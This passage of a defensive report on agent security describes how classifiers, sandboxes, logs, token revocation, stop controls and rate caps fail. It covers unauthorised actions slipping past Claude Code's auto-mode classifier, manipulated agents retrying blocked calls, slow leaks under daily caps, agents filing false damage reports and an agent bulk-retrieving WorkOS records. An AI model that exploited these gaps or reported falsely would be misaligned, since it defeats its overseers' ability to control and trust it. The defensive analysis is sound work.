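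Auto mode did much worse in a harsher test. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the test placed permitted and forbidden targets next to each other. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 unauthorised actions, or 81%, and blocked 19.8% of the authorised ones. Some actions, such as edits inside the project folder, skip the classifier, but even among the kinds of action the classifier reviews, auto mode let through 70.3% of the unauthorised ones. An obviously destructive command is much easier to catch than an ordinary one aimed at the wrong folder, and a bank's agents probably make the second kind of mistake more often.

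### Isolation also hides the agent

Many companies run endpoint detection software, which monitors the programs on each computer for signs of an attack. When corporate security teams evaluated Anthropic's Cowork, they asked why this software couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. The boundary that confines Claude also keeps the security software out, so the virtual machine appears to it as a single program.

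Anthropic lets administrators retrieve Cowork's event logs after the events occur, but acknowledges that this is not live monitoring. An administrator who retrieves the logs once an hour may not learn of a theft until an hour after it happens.

The bank can recover some visibility by monitoring the points where the agent's traffic leaves the virtual machine. The database can log every read, and the outbound proxy can log every connection. Neither log would show that a program inside the machine was ruining a spreadsheet in a mounted folder. The agent could report the damage itself, but a failing agent may give a false report. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors therefore recommend several independent monitoring systems that compare agents' reports with system logs.

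Zero data retention at the model supplier involves a similar trade-off. A supplier that keeps no prompts has less to leak but fewer records to search, and the Indian organisations in CERT-In's advisory learned of the intrusions only from such records.

### Logs that combine silos

Detectors work better with the content of each call, so the bank might want to store every prompt and result in one searchable log. Under the Bell-LaPadula rules, that log would need the label {retail, advisory, staff}. Anyone who could search it could read data from all three silos without querying the silos' databases.

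Stored conversations also attract thieves. Arghire (2026), in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*, reports that attackers broke into Fireworks AI, a supplier to the note-taking service Notion, and accessed chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces. Most of the transcripts were unattributable, which gives the people in them some protection but presumably makes them harder to warn.

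OpenAI advises companies to record who started a task, which agent acted, what tool and destination it used, and what changed, while removing or minimising sensitive content. These records are enough to reconstruct many incidents and contain more information than the metadata in Zavrak's test. But a detector that never receives the text would still miss a private sentence in an ordinary letter.

The bank could run a separate detector in each silo. Each detector would read the full content of its silo but send only alerts and record numbers to the central security team. An investigator would need the silo owner's permission to open the records behind an alert. This would slow down investigations that involve several silos, though the bank could agree on an emergency procedure beforehand.

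### Shutting an agent off

Suppose an alert shows that the staff agent is sending records to an unknown address. The bank could respond in this order:

1. **Stop the task.** The harness ends the agent's run and refuses to start another.
2. **Revoke its tokens.** The token service stops issuing credentials and has each database refuse the existing ones.
3. **Block the destination.** The outbound proxy refuses the address for every agent, in case another has read the same instructions.
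4. **Check delegated work.** Responders look for helpers, queued messages and scheduled jobs that the agent created.
5. **Restore the data.** They replace damaged records from a copy made before the first abnormal action.

OpenAI's guide explains that stopping a task and revoking its authority are separate acts. Ending the agent's run doesn't cancel a token that another service already holds, so that service can keep using it. Revoking the token doesn't stop work that has already begun, such as a large export that the database approved a minute earlier.

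Revoking an agent's access and stopping its process may not stop an action it has already started. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that makes a reservation with an outside provider and queues a message to complete it. The operator cancels the task, receives a confirmation, revokes the token, and sees the agent's process end. But the queue has already accepted the message, so a remote worker can still complete the reservation. If that worker also serves another department, shutting it down would interrupt legitimate work.

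Zhu and Wang's solution has two parts. A central ledger retires the agent's authority so that nobody can issue new credentials under it. Every service that can make a lasting change then sets up a "fence" that blocks any action that depends on the retired authority. In their simulations, an action that the agent had already scheduled still took effect when the operator only cancelled the task or only retired the authority, but it failed once the service had a fence. If a service can't confirm that its fence is in place, the result is "indeterminate", and waiting longer doesn't make it a success. The simulations didn't involve real providers, many of which may not offer this confirmation.

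Stop controls may not work properly. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) measured how well agent frameworks enforce them. According to Zhu and Wang's summary of the results, some work continued after a cancellation or timeout, and some steps ran again.

A service can catch revoked tokens quickly by checking each one with a central server, but this slows down every request, according to *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026). Alternatively, tokens can expire after about five minutes, so a revoked agent loses access when it can't renew its token. The delay before access ends grows with each level of delegation. If a helper's token can outlive its parent's by up to five minutes, a helper three levels down could keep working for 15 minutes.

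*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls revocation largely unsolved for tokens that agents narrow and pass on without contacting the issuer. Macaroons are such tokens, but the bank can easily revoke them at its own database. Every macaroon derived from the staff agent's contains the same token number, so the database can refuse them all by blocking that number. Revocation is harder when the tokens work at many companies' services, because every service has to be notified.

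*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes contracts under which revoking an agent's original authority also invalidates every credential derived from it, including those of its helpers. Such a contract could settle the legal position of anything the agent does afterwards, but services still have to refuse the invalidated credentials. The paper also describes NVIDIA's OpenShell, which runs agents in sandboxes and automates part of this process. Whenever a sandbox restarts, OpenShell issues new credentials and invalidates the old ones.

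Revoking an agent's access is easier to order when it affects little else. Anthropic gives each Cowork session its own limited token, which an administrator can revoke without cancelling the user's own token. The bank could then cut off a personnel officer's agent while the officer carried on working.

### What each minute of delay exposes

The number of records a failing agent can expose is at most its read rate multiplied by the time until its access ends. Suppose the staff agent reads 200 records a minute:

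```
records exposed  ≤  read rate × time until access ends

detected after 60 minutes, stopped in 5      200 ×  65 = 13,000
token stays usable for another 60 minutes    200 × 125 = 25,000
hard cap of 1,000 reads a day                             1,000
```

A bank that stops the agent promptly but forgets to revoke its token nearly doubles the number of records it loses. If tokens expired after five minutes, it would lose at most 14,000. At this speed, an undetected agent would have read all 30,000 staff records in two and a half hours.

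The agent reaches the hard cap after five minutes, and the cap works even if nobody has noticed a problem. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* recommends a similar cap on how many operations a credential allows, because this limits the loss even when the credential is revoked late. The bank should count records instead of operations, since a single query can return the whole table. The database should also keep one count for the agent and all its helpers, or each helper would get its own limit of 1,000 records.

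A daily cap is much weaker against a slow leak. An agent that stayed just under the limit could read every staff record in 30 days, and once that rate had become normal, there would be no unusual peak in volume. Some legitimate jobs also exceed the cap, such as a monthly payroll check of all 30,000 employees. The bank could run that job under a separate identity that can read salaries but cannot send anything outside.

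### Five days at WorkOS

In October 2026, an AI agent got into an internal tool at WorkOS, which sells login and access-control software. A security researcher had been testing the agent and had not meant it to contact WorkOS. Sales and other customer-facing staff used the tool to look up accounts. WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) gives the following timeline:

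| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 October | The agent first accessed the tool |
| 30 October | The agent retrieved records in bulk. WorkOS noticed and removed public access to the tool |
| 30–31 October | WorkOS secured the tool's login, replaced or revoked the credentials of connected services, and restricted its other internal tools |
| 2 November | WorkOS published a first notice and began to inform customers |
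| 3–5 November | The researcher came forward, and a forensics firm confirmed the account |

WorkOS named four gaps. Anyone on the internet could reach the tool, and it accepted a predictable credential meant for developers' own computers. It did not limit the rate of requests. The company's monitoring failed to detect the agent for five days, and the bulk retrieval was over by the time an employee noticed unusually heavy use of a connected system.

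WorkOS acted on the day it noticed, but by then it could protect only the data that the agent hadn't already taken. A rate limit would have slowed the bulk retrieval. The tool also combined records from the company's sales, support and customer communication systems, so one weak credential exposed data from all of them. WorkOS found no effect on data outside its sales and support systems.

WorkOS's first notice, *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), mentioned an AI-assisted hacking framework and warned of a growing number of attacks by agents. Four days later, WorkOS attributed the access to an accident. Its first measures were still right, since a company has to close an open tool whether or not anyone meant harm. The cause matters more for what happens to the data taken. The researcher confirmed deleting it and not sharing it, whereas a criminal would have had no reason to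 delete it or keep it private.

### Restoring data

Responders have to restore from a backup made before the abnormal behaviour began. If the agent at WorkOS had altered records from the start, they would have needed a backup from before 25 October.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* advises responders to assume that a destructive agent will also target the backups. Ordinary agents should not have access to the accounts that manage backups or be able to make many backups expire at once. At least one copy should be offline or under separate administration. The paper also recommends making shared storage read-only during an incident to limit further damage before anyone has found the cause.

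Restoring a whole database can destroy legitimate work. Suppose the staff agent wrongly changed 400 leave balances over five days, while officers made 2,000 correct changes to other records. Going back to the last clean backup would undo all 2,400 changes. If the log records which agent made each change, the bank can restore only the 400 balances, though it must also check any payments or letters based on the wrong figures.

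The agent needs repair too, because its memory may still contain harmful instructions. The same paper recommends rebuilding the agent's instructions, memory and document indexes from protected copies, then testing it before gradually restoring its network access.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, notes that most safety systems for agents detect or block harmful actions but do little to repair the damage. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes a system that attempts the repair. After a tool call, the agent uses a written rule to check for an incident, such as having copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder. If it finds that it has, it deletes the copy and abandons the task. It then writes a new rule to block similar plans. In tests on three types of agent, the system detected more than 90% of incidents, and more than 95% of its repairs succeeded.

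AIR is better suited to mistakes than to manipulation, because the agent that caused the incident also has to find and repair it. Deleting the copied file doesn't help if somebody has already read it. OpenAI would limit automatic responses to well-defined containment steps that people have approved beforehand, and leave serious or ambiguous incidents to human responders.

### Cut-offs that fire by mistake

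An automatic cut-off meant to prevent outages can also cause one. On 23 July 2025, a faulty code change made WorkOS's rate limiter refuse legitimate requests from some customers for about four and a half hours, according to WorkOS's *Some API endpoints were erroneously rate-limited*. The affected services included one that handles logins. WorkOS has also had trouble because a rate limit was missing.

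A rule that works correctly can also stop harmless activity. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026) describes a monitor that flagged any program making at least 60 requests a minute. During a stress test that sent about 250 samples a second, the monitor flagged harmless requests too. Such a rule would catch the bank's failing agent within a minute if the agent requested 200 records one at a time, but it would also interrupt the monthly payroll check.

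Even when false alarms are rare, they add up over a long task. If Claude Code's classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless calls, independently of one another, a task with 200 calls has a 55% chance of at least one wrongful block. Ending the task at the first block would make the agent impractical for long tasks. Anthropic instead has the agent look for a safer way to continue, and stops it only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. This allows for occasional errors but also gives a manipulated agent several attempts to get a harmful call past the classifier.

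The bank could require stronger evidence for cut-offs that would do more harm if made by mistake. Pausing outgoing messages for ten minutes while an officer reviews them would do little harm, so a weak signal could be enough to trigger a pause. Cancelling every credential in the retail silo would stop service to 2,000,000 customers, so it should probably require strong evidence or a person's decision. Each silo should have its own cut-off, because a faulty update to a shared one could stop all three agents at once.
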